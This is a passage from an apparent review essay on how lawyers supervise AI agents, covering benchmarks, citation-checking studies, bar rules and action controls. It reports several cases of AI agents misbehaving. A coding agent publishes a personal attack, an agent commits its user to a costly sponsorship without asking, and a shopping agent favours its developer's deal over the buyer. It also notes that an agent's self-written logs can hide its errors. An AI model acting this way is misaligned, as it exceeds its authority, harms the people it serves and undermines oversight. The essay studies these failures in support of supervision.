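*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that experienced public defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, and found problems in 66% of the answers, including missed nuances of legal context. The tool had only a small set of briefs to work from, and the 66% figure doesn't separate minor problems from serious ones.

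### Agents on whole assignments

Harvey, a legal AI company, has published a benchmark of longer assignments. In one sample task, an agent reads the contracts of a company up for sale, finds the clauses that a change of ownership would affect, and writes a report for the deal team. The agent passes only if the report meets every criterion.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 120 private tasks as of November 19. The leader, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 27.08% of the tasks although it met 96.3% of the individual criteria. If a task had 35 independent criteria, an agent with a 96.3% chance of meeting each one would meet all of them only about 27% of the time.

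Another evaluation company, Artificial Analysis, runs its own version, the *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which gives no credit for work that contains a materially misleading falsehood. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 scored highest, with 20.8%. The top scores on the two versions aren't comparable because the scoring methods differ.

The counts of material hallucinations may be more useful to a supervising lawyer than the pass rates. Among the 15 top-ranked entries, the counts ranged from 0.03 to 1.68 per task. Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest count but also met the largest share of the criteria, 96.0%. A report can therefore cover nearly everything the lawyer asked for and still contain one or two seriously misleading statements, and a partner who reviewed it against a list of required topics might well approve it.

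Agents have improved quickly on this kind of work. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that performance on Harvey's benchmark rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. Harvey later removed 17 criteria that no agent could have satisfied, so flaws in the test caused some of the earlier failures. On LegalReasonBench, another set of assignments, no model had completed any matter in full.

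When only 27% of the work passes, the other 73% can still be useful. A draft with one missing point can save a lawyer hours if she can tell which point is missing. Neither Harvey leaderboard includes a score for human lawyers, and a good associate would presumably fail some of the tasks too.

### Errors that software can catch

Williams divides drafting errors into errors of commission, which appear in the text, and errors of omission, which do not. Software can look up the citations in a draft to see whether any are fabricated, but it has no citation to look up when the draft omits the controlling case.

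In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a set of 1,300 short passages and tested AI checkers on 390 of them. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were AI-generated statements about what a case had decided. The table gives the share of errors found by a checker that ran on GPT-5, a 2025 model, and could search legal databases and the web.

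| Error | How to find it | Share the GPT-5 checker found |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case, or a real citation under the wrong name | Look up the citation | More than 80% |
| Altered quotation | Search the opinion for the words | 95.2% |
| Wrong page number | Compare with a paginated copy | 52.8% |
| Misstated holding | Read the opinion and compare | 83.2% |
| Omitted authority | Repeat the research | Not tested |

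The result for misstated holdings probably overstates how well checkers catch them. Of the 300 AI-written statements in the full set, 258 were wrong, so a checker that flagged nearly everything would have scored well. Real misreadings are also often arguable, and finding a matching sentence doesn't settle what a case stands for. The result for page numbers was poor because free databases often lack the official pagination.

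False alarms are a bigger obstacle to using such checkers. The GPT-5 system found 84.4% of all the errors, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset were wrong, far more than in a normal brief. If the checkers flagged good citations at the same rate in a brief whose 40 citations were all correct, the GPT-5 system would raise roughly 16 false alarms and Claude Code two or three. A lawyer could investigate three, but if every brief produced 16, she would soon start dismissing the warnings.

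Better databases would remove some of the false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free case-law database, did not find. The GPT-5 system flagged a quarter of these as errors, and one running on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds. A firm with a subscription to a commercial database could presumably get fewer false alarms than either.

*Legal Research Bench* comes closest to measuring omissions, because its attorneys had already done the research and knew what a complete answer needed, while a lawyer reviewing an agent's memo has no list of what it should contain.

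### How people work with AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students who used GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and unevenly.

A larger trial with newer tools found clearer gains. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources. Each participating student did two assignments with each tool and two without AI (Law Quadrangle, 2025). LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that 127 students took part and that the tools substantially improved quality in four of the six assignments. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in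 five. Two law firms helped pay for the trial, and the vendors supplied free access but no money.

The students' mistakes are more relevant to supervision than how fast they worked. An earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that work done with o1-preview contained some hallucinations, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as many as work done without AI. The students using o1-preview evidently missed some false statements. Nobody can calculate what share of the errors they caught, because the graders did not see the ones students had already removed.

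*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a trial of an AI assistant for people who check debt claims that the debtor hasn't answered. The assistant highlighted and cited passages in the documents, and its users became faster and more accurate. The paper also summarizes an earlier experiment with 206 law students, in which AI highlighting cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. The partner defending Brandt Pumps might therefore review contracts better with an agent that points her to the relevant clause than with one that only describes it.

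Using AI doesn't necessarily weaken the skills that checking requires. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz discusses a follow-up trial in which students who had used AI early in an assignment did better later, after the researchers took it away. The discussion also covers the risks of using AI to revise legal analysis.

Over-reliance is harder to measure. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. This is weak evidence, because the students graded themselves and careful students may find more fabrications. But if bad experiences do make people careful, people will become less careful as tools improve. A tool's stated confidence is no substitute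 for checking. In the same study, Meta AI's stated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10, yet 31.7% of its results were high-confidence errors.

Lawyers also miss errors that have nothing to do with AI. The checkers that Liu and colleagues tested found more than ten citation slips in the original briefs, which lawyers wrote before they had chatbots and presumably checked before filing.

None of these studies planted errors in an AI draft and counted how many a practicing lawyer found. Williams concludes that existing studies of legal AI don't measure how likely a reviewer is to catch an error.

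### A brief with 40 citations

Without a measured catch rate, any estimate of what review achieves has to use assumed numbers, as this illustrative example does. Suppose an agent drafts a brief for Brandt with 40 citations, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If the partner catches nine errors in ten, the chance that any given citation is still wrong falls to 0.1%, and the chance that at least one error survives falls to 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%.

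The result depends heavily on the tool. When Liu and colleagues gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting prompts, the share of citations that were fabricated or mismatched fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations would have a 93% chance of containing at least one such citation, and the same careful partner would still miss at least one in about 23% of briefs. An agent that looks up each case should fabricate far fewer citations, but it could still misread the cases.

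The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful because they often share a cause, such as a bad search or a misunderstanding of the issue. Restrepo and colleagues argue from a highly simplified mathematical model that fabrication is most likely on novel or unsettled questions. If the errors in the Brandt example always came in groups of four, only about 10% of briefs would contain any, rather than 33%, but each of those would have at least four, quite possibly all in support of the same argument.

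The partner is also more likely to miss some kinds of error than others. Suppose three quarters of the errors are fake cases, all of which she catches, and the rest are misread holdings, of which she catches 60%. She then catches 90% of errors overall. If the vendor eliminates the fake cases, she will catch only 60% of the remaining errors, even though she works as hard as before.

Her attention is also unlikely to stay constant. At a 1% error rate, two briefs in three contain no wrong citations, so she will usually check all 40 and find no errors. Restrepo and colleagues warn that a run of correct output builds trust just before a fabrication appears. If she skims half the briefs and catches only one in five of their errors, the chance that a brief goes out with an error rises from 4% to about 16%.

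Two reviewers who each caught nine errors in ten independently would cut the risk to 0.4%, but they are unlikely to be fully independent. Each may relax because the other is checking, and both will tend to miss the same subtle misreading. An AI checker built on the same model as the drafting agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

### Wrong actions

*Legal Research Bench* and Vals AI's version of the Harvey test grade only an agent's finished work, not the steps that led to it. In the first, agents could search, read and submit an answer. In the second, they could work with files and run commands but had no internet access, so they could not email an opponent or file a motion.

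*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in legal agents, describes the reliability of legal AI in multi-step work with tools as "largely uncharacterized". Williams adds that agents may fail in ways that have no counterpart in a single exchange with a chatbot.

Nobody appears to have measured whether lawyers notice an agent's wrong actions as well as they notice wrong sentences. There is reason to expect them to do worse with actions, because a wrong action may leave only a line in a log, while a wrong sentence stays in the draft until someone reads it. Suppose Brandt's agent asks the partner to approve an email to the buyer's lawyers with 900 files attached. The request looks the same whether or not her settlement memo is among them. Similarly, if the agent searched an outdated folder, its report could describe every document it read accurately and still be wrong about the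 case.

Some actions, however, are easier to check than text. Software can compare a recipient's address with an approved list, and a person can quickly see that an email is going to the wrong company. Checking whether a brief misreads a holding takes much longer.

Researchers could test this by showing lawyers records of an agent's work with two kinds of planted mistakes, wrong actions (such as attaching a document from another client's file) and errors in the text, and comparing how many of each the lawyers caught. They would also have to count how often the lawyers blocked correct actions, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.

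## Whether rules for supervising people carry over to AI agents

Bar associations have had to advise lawyers on supervising AI agents before researchers have tested how well such supervision works. Most have reasoned that an AI agent is one more assistant, like the junior lawyers, paralegals and outside contractors whose work lawyers already answer for, so the existing rules on supervision are enough.

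The analogy has some basis in the rules. *Who supervises the system?* (Meyers and Adler, 2026) points out that in 2012 the American Bar Association changed the title of Rule 5.3 from nonlawyer "Assistants" to nonlawyer "Assistance" and extended its comments to technology-enabled services. The analogy also explains some newer limits. For example, Florida's proposed opinion, which Robert describes, would stop agents from taking depositions, a task lawyers can't delegate to paralegals either.

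Several authorities think existing duties suffice. According to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026), Alabama's bar holds that AI "recontextualizes" lawyers' duties without adding any. In *Algorithmic Ethics in an Era of Agentic AI Advocacy*, the law professor Murray (2026) calls the profession's principles "primary and sufficient guideposts". But Murray overstates the agreement in reporting a "broad and firm consensus" that an AI agent counts as nonlawyer assistance under Rule 5.3. California derives the duty to supervise an agent from competence, and NWSidebar reads Oregon's opinion as applying Rule 5.3 to the vendor rather than the agent.

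The analogy with human assistants easily shows that a lawyer is responsible for what her AI agent does, but that conclusion hardly needs the analogy, since she would be just as responsible for a motion however she drafted it. The analogy gives much weaker support for the conclusion that the ordinary methods of supervising people will catch enough of an agent's mistakes. Those methods depend on several things that are usually true of human assistants, and each is only partly true of agents.

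### A track record that can expire

A partner learns over the years that one paralegal never misses a deadline and another is careless with numbers, and she checks their work accordingly. An agent's record is less useful to her. The vendor may replace the underlying model without changing the product's name or screen, so her experience may be with a model that is no longer in use. A person who is careful with one kind of document is also usually careful with others, while AI models' scores vary widely from one field of law to the next.

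The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 allows less checking of familiar tools. LawSnap's *AI Professional Ethics* (2026) reports sharp criticism that this contradicts research the ABA itself cited.

A firm can, however, test software in ways it cannot test an employee. It can keep documents from closed cases, with the lawyers' privilege decisions attached, and run each new version on all of them before using it on a live file, whereas it has to judge a new paralegal mostly on a résumé and references. The firm can also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model. Morris, who commented on California's draft rules, includes periodic review of vendor changes among the measures firms might adopt.

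These tests have to be fairly large. If the old version missed 2 of 100 privileged documents and the new one missed 6, the difference could easily be random. A firm would need several hundred privileged documents to have a good chance of detecting a change of that size.

The firm defending Brandt Pumps may not have that many documents, or anyone to run the test. An ABA task force found that large firms can afford secure systems and staff to review them, while small firms and solo lawyers may not be able to, according to Bloomberg Government's *ABA Highlights AI's Challenges for Legal Education and Liability*. Testing can replace personal experience, but most lawyers would need someone else to test each version and publish the results.

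### What review costs

Partners have time to supervise because reading a memo takes much less time than writing one. When an agent does the work, review can take up most of the human time. Murray imagines a lawyer who spends 30 minutes instructing an agent to carry out due diligence, after which the agent works for 20 hours. If she then spends two hours checking the report, review accounts for 80% of the human time on the job, so a firm that wants to lower its price further has almost nothing else to cut.

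Lawyers may also become worse at reviewing work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that prolonged use of automated systems erodes the skills that oversight requires. They add that developers tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no way to do it well. A partner who spots an odd clause today probably read thousands of contracts as an associate, but future partners may not have had that practice.

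The evidence on skills is mixed. In the follow-up trial that Schwarcz has discussed, law students who had used AI early in an assignment did better when they later worked without it. This suggests that the erosion of skills may be avoidable, but a single assignment is weak evidence about effects over a career.

The cost of review is also a less serious problem when compared with the cost of having a person do the work. Without the agent, the client would pay for 20 hours of a person's work, so the lawyer could spend eight hours checking the agent's report and still finish in less than half the time. Checking is faster still if the agent links each statement to a page.

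The agent's omissions still take a long time to find, because the lawyer would have to read the contracts it set aside. She can read a sample of them or accept the risk that the agent missed something. Partners take the same risk with human associates, but they have more reason to if they know the associate well.

### Duties, penalties and good faith

Junior lawyers have their own professional duties, and a partner's instructions generally don't excuse breaking them. Washington State Bar News' *Do You Have a Minute?* (2026) explains that Rule 5.1 can also make a supervising lawyer personally responsible for another lawyer's misconduct. Both lawyers therefore have reason to stop a dishonest filing. Meyers and Adler write that an AI agent, by contrast, has "no license to lose or judgment to train".

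Paralegals don't have a license either, which is the best reply to the objection that AI agents are unlicensed. Under the comment to Rule 5.3, lawyers should take into account that nonlawyers lack legal training and are not subject to professional discipline. The drafters evidently expected supervision to make up for a helper's lack of a license.

A paralegal can lose her job, and most people also want to do decent work when nobody is watching. Supervisors rely on that good faith more than the rules acknowledge, but they can't assume it of an agent. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, cites a software maintainer's February 2026 report that a coding agent wrote and published a personal attack after a project rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly given it broad freedom and did not review the post.

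Half-hearted work by an agent would be harder to notice than a public attack. Lawyers often represent people whose conduct others find objectionable. A firm could check whether an agent serves these clients as well as others by giving it matched tasks for a sympathetic client and an unsympathetic one.

An agent's output may also favor the agent's supplier. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a shopping agent that finds an item at both $425 and $450 and buys it at the higher price because the agent's developer has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty. The buyer may never learn of the lower price. A legal publisher's research agent could favor the publisher's own treatises, and a lawyer who read only the agent's memo could not tell.

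### Questions the agent doesn't ask

Suppose the buyer in the Brandt case requests "all complaints about the seals". A paralegal finds inspection reports in which the plant manager criticizes the seals, and asks the partner whether those count. An agent may choose one interpretation and continue without asking.

Yao recounts how, in early 2026, Sebastian Heyneman told an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and, without asking Heyneman, committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). A human assistant would almost certainly have woken him before agreeing. Heyneman couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

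Software can be made safer than a person in this respect, because a program can block payments, emails or filings until someone approves them, whatever the model outputs. A spending limit of zero would have prevented the Davos commitment. The block doesn't depend on the agent having doubts or raising them, whereas junior lawyers sometimes fail to ask because they are embarrassed.

Murray would put such stopping points into an addendum to the engagement letter, along with the tasks an agent may do and the client's role in approving its limits. Murray also thinks the existing Rule 1.2, which divides decisions between lawyer and client, almost certainly requires the client's informed consent before an agent negotiates on the client's behalf.

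Blocks only work for events that someone has foreseen and that software can recognize, which includes sending an email but not deciding what "complaints" means. The partner could tell the agent to list every ambiguous term before it starts searching. That would help, but the agent may leave out the term that matters. The comparison with a human assistant therefore remains weak for questions of interpretation.

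### Errors outside the finished product

Morris gives several examples of faults that are not visible in a draft, although a lawyer who reviews one assumes that they are. The text may be accurate even though the system missed a decisive record, worked from incomplete sources, or used data that the lawyer had no right to disclose. Meyers and Adler conclude that lawyers now supervise "a system of delegated decisions" rather than an answer.

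Sometimes a lawyer has no chance to review the draft. Solicitors Journal's *Governing agentic AI in legal practice* compares a model that drafts a bad clause, which a lawyer then corrects, with an agent that drafts the same clause, updates the contract and emails it to the client. O'Grady and O'Grady (2025), in *Agentic Workflows in the Practice of Law*, observe that the difference between a tool and an autonomous agent can be "little more than the ability to hit send". A firm can therefore often turn an agent into a tool by removing a single permission.

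People also conceal errors in their work, often unintentionally. If a junior lawyer skips a box of documents, the partner may never find out, whereas an agent's software can record every file the agent opened. Murray therefore wants supervisors to be able to follow an agent's steps and stated reasoning as it works ("observability") and to reconstruct them afterwards ("traceability").

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) are less confident about records, because the system that took an action may also write the explanation for it, and a concise summary can hide where the work went wrong. They also distinguish keeping a log from accountability, which requires someone with the power to question what happened and demand a correction. A partner who never opens the log gets no protection from it before something goes wrong, and may get none afterward.

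A second agent could read what the supervising lawyer doesn't have time for. O'Grady and O'Grady propose agents that act as a firm's ethics counsel. They quote an immigration lawyer who forgot to send an agency the documents needed to start a client's biometric processing, and realized it too late for the asylum hearing. Reviewing drafts couldn't have caught the mistake because there was no draft, but an agent monitoring the case could have sent a reminder.

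The lawyer's mistake in the article was real, but the rescue is hypothetical, and one co-author runs a legal technology company. A checking agent could also miss the same errors as the agent it monitors. Still, missed deadlines are a common cause of malpractice, and software is well suited to tracking deadlines.

### Control before the agent acts

Many practitioners have concluded that lawyers should set limits before an agent starts work instead of relying on checking the results afterwards. According to LawSnap, commentators call this approach "human-at-the-helm". ACEDS's *Agentic AI Liability* reports that some firms are adding approval checkpoints, detailed logs, sampling, and triggers that refer certain problems to a person.

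Morris complains that California's proposed comments on supervision regulate "people who use systems" without describing controls for systems that can act. Morris suggests measures such as defined limits on authority, role-based access, approved data sources, and human approval before irreversible actions. Managers would be responsible for vetting and configuring an agent. Individual lawyers could reasonably rely on a tool the firm had approved unless they saw warning signs.

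That division of responsibility partly answers Stephens's question about who counts as the supervising lawyer when an agent runs overnight. Under Morris's approach, whoever set the agent's limits would remain responsible for them while it ran, and the lawyer who used the results in the morning would be responsible for reviewing them.

Shi and DiFranzo warn that people who must constantly approve an agent's actions become tired and stop paying attention. They would put checkpoints where an action is consequential and hard to reverse, where the agent is very uncertain, or where an action affects people other than the user. The Brandt partner would then approve each email to the buyer's lawyers but not each search.

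A supervising lawyer may have trouble finding out what controls an agent offers. Shi and DiFranzo examined how clearly 63 public sources on agents in general, including 46 research papers, described the controls around an agent's actions.

| Feature | Sources that showed it clearly |
|---|---|
| How the system controls the use of tools | 40 |
| Records for monitoring the agent | 37 |
| Where a person or policy can stop it | 6 |
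| Checks by something independent of the agent | 4 |
| Ways to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| Ways for affected people to challenge an action | 1 |

These figures cover only public information, and vendors may have controls they don't describe. But a law firm needs this information before it signs a contract, so it should ask the vendor for it.

Controlling an agent in advance also doesn't ensure that its work is good. An agent with permission to draft a motion may still draft an unpersuasive one, and an approval prompt before filing is useless if the lawyer hasn't read the motion. Firms need permissions and approvals for actions, and ordinary review for text. Under the California bar's principle that oversight should grow with autonomy, they should increase both as agents become more autonomous.

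The practitioners disagree with the bar associations less than their language suggests. Rule 5.3 requires "reasonable efforts", which could easily include blocking an agent from sending email, and Alabama's bar already recommends a human checkpoint before an agent acts. The two groups still disagree about whether to put such controls in the rules. If the rules do not specify controls, a lawyer may learn only at a disciplinary hearing that her settings were unreasonable. But a detailed list could be obsolete within a year or two, which is a good reason to require approval for kinds of action, such as sending anything outside the firm, rather than prescribe particular software.

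Practice may be lagging behind this debate. Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026) observes that much of firms' everyday supervision of AI still looks as supervision did before AI.

### Agency law and new standards of care

Some scholars start from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. The definition of "agent" that Riedl and Desai quote requires both sides to agree that the agent will act for the other person (the principal) and under that person's control. An AI agent does not meet this definition because software cannot agree to anything.

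An AI agent also cannot pay for its mistakes. Riedl and Desai explain that a human agent authorized to spend $100 on a delivery who spends $150 may owe the extra $50. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) mentions that AI agents lack legal personhood and that it is challenging to hold their users vicariously liable. Vicarious liability normally makes one person liable for another person's wrong, and software is not a person who can commit a wrong.

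For a law firm's opponents, this gap may not matter much. Principals who want to escape liability usually argue that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). If an AI agent is merely a partner's instrument, she can't easily argue that it exceeded its authority, because an email it sends from her account is her own email.

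She could have difficulty even under agency law. The doctrine of ostensible authority binds a principal whose own words or conduct led an outsider to rely reasonably on the agent's authority. Letting software write to the buyer's lawyers under her name looks like such conduct, even if she had privately limited the software's authority.

Agency law is more useful as a source of ideas about what agents should do. Riedl and Desai argue that developers have paid too little attention to loyalty and to telling outsiders whom an agent represents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarizes a proposal for "Law-Following AI", which would refuse illegal actions even if its principal ordered them. Proponents treat these systems as legal actors that have duties but are not legal persons.

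This would restore something like a junior lawyer's independent duty to refuse. It could also cause trouble in litigation, where lawyers may legitimately argue that a court should change the law. An agent that openly declined such work would at least let the lawyer do it herself.

Yao, by contrast, would adapt tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Under the doctrine of "frolic and detour", an employer generally isn't liable when an employee abandons work for a personal errand. Yao would apply this doctrine, along with strict product liability, to agents that change their own intermediate goals without checking with the user. Developers would have to meet a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which requires checking constraints, being open about uncertainty, confirming plans with the user, and keeping logs that courts can use as evidence.

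A client harmed by a lawyer's AI agent wouldn't need this standard to sue the lawyer, because the lawyer owes the client a duty of care directly. The standard would be more useful to a lawyer trying to recover the loss from the vendor. Yao notes that a California statute, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising its autonomy as a standalone defense, so neither the lawyer nor the vendor could simply blame the software there.

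### What other fields could borrow

Other professions and businesses also have to supervise AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the legal profession's method as "making the human answerable". That method depends heavily on institutions that many other fields don't have, but some of the safeguards lawyers use would work almost anywhere.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Where it would be weak or missing |
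|---|---|---|
| Certifying work by signature | A named person who faces a penalty for a false signature | Marketing, customer service |
| Checking by the other side | An opponent with access to the work and a reason to search it | Hiring, internal reports |
| Orders to explain and sanctions | A judge or another body with similar powers | Private services with no regulator |
| Suspension from practice | A license | Unlicensed occupations |
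| Access limits and approval before actions | Software settings and someone to maintain them | Few places |
| Retesting after a model changes | Past cases with known answers | New kinds of work |

The opponent is probably the hardest check to replace. Avianca's lawyers discovered ChatGPT's fake cases because they had a strong reason to look them up. A job applicant rejected by an agent may not know that an agent was involved, and cannot see the other applications. Even in law, no opponent checks the advice a client receives in private. An employer could pay an auditor to search for mistakes, particularly among the applicants its agent rejected, but the auditor would have less at stake than an opposing litigant.

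Rules that make a licensed person sign for work carry over better to AI agents. Engineers seal drawings, auditors sign opinions and doctors sign prescriptions, and all of them can lose their licenses. A company could also name an employee to answer for its customer service agent. But if she can't change the agent's settings or shut it down, naming her will do little except give the company someone to blame.

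Judges who use AI are an intermediate case. They must give reasons and usually face appeal, but no opponent reviews their draft judgments. The Kerala High Court in India responded in July 2025 with a policy that, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, bars the district judiciary from using generative tools for decisions or legal reasoning but allows them for administrative work and translation if someone verifies the output.

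People affected by an agent also need a way to complain. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The operator may have a complete record of the cancellation while the passenger has no notice and no way to get it corrected. In a lawsuit, the other side can ask the judge to act. For airline passengers, the airline would have to create a complaints process, or a regulator would have to impose one.

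Access limits and approval steps don't depend on these legal rules. A hospital can stop an agent from sending a prescription just as a law firm can stop one from sending a brief. But someone must have a reason to maintain these controls when they become inconvenient. Lawyers have one because they could lose their licenses. In other fields, the pressure might come from insurers, some of which already exclude or limit coverage for more autonomous uses of AI, according to ACEDS.

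How much approval a field needs also depends on how easily it can reverse a mistake. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code. Lawyers have a partial remedy in Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which can preserve the privilege in a memo that an agent accidentally emailed to the other side, though a recipient who has read the memo still knows what it said. A hospital has no similar remedy once a patient has taken the wrong drug, so it has more reason than a law firm to require approval before an agent acts.
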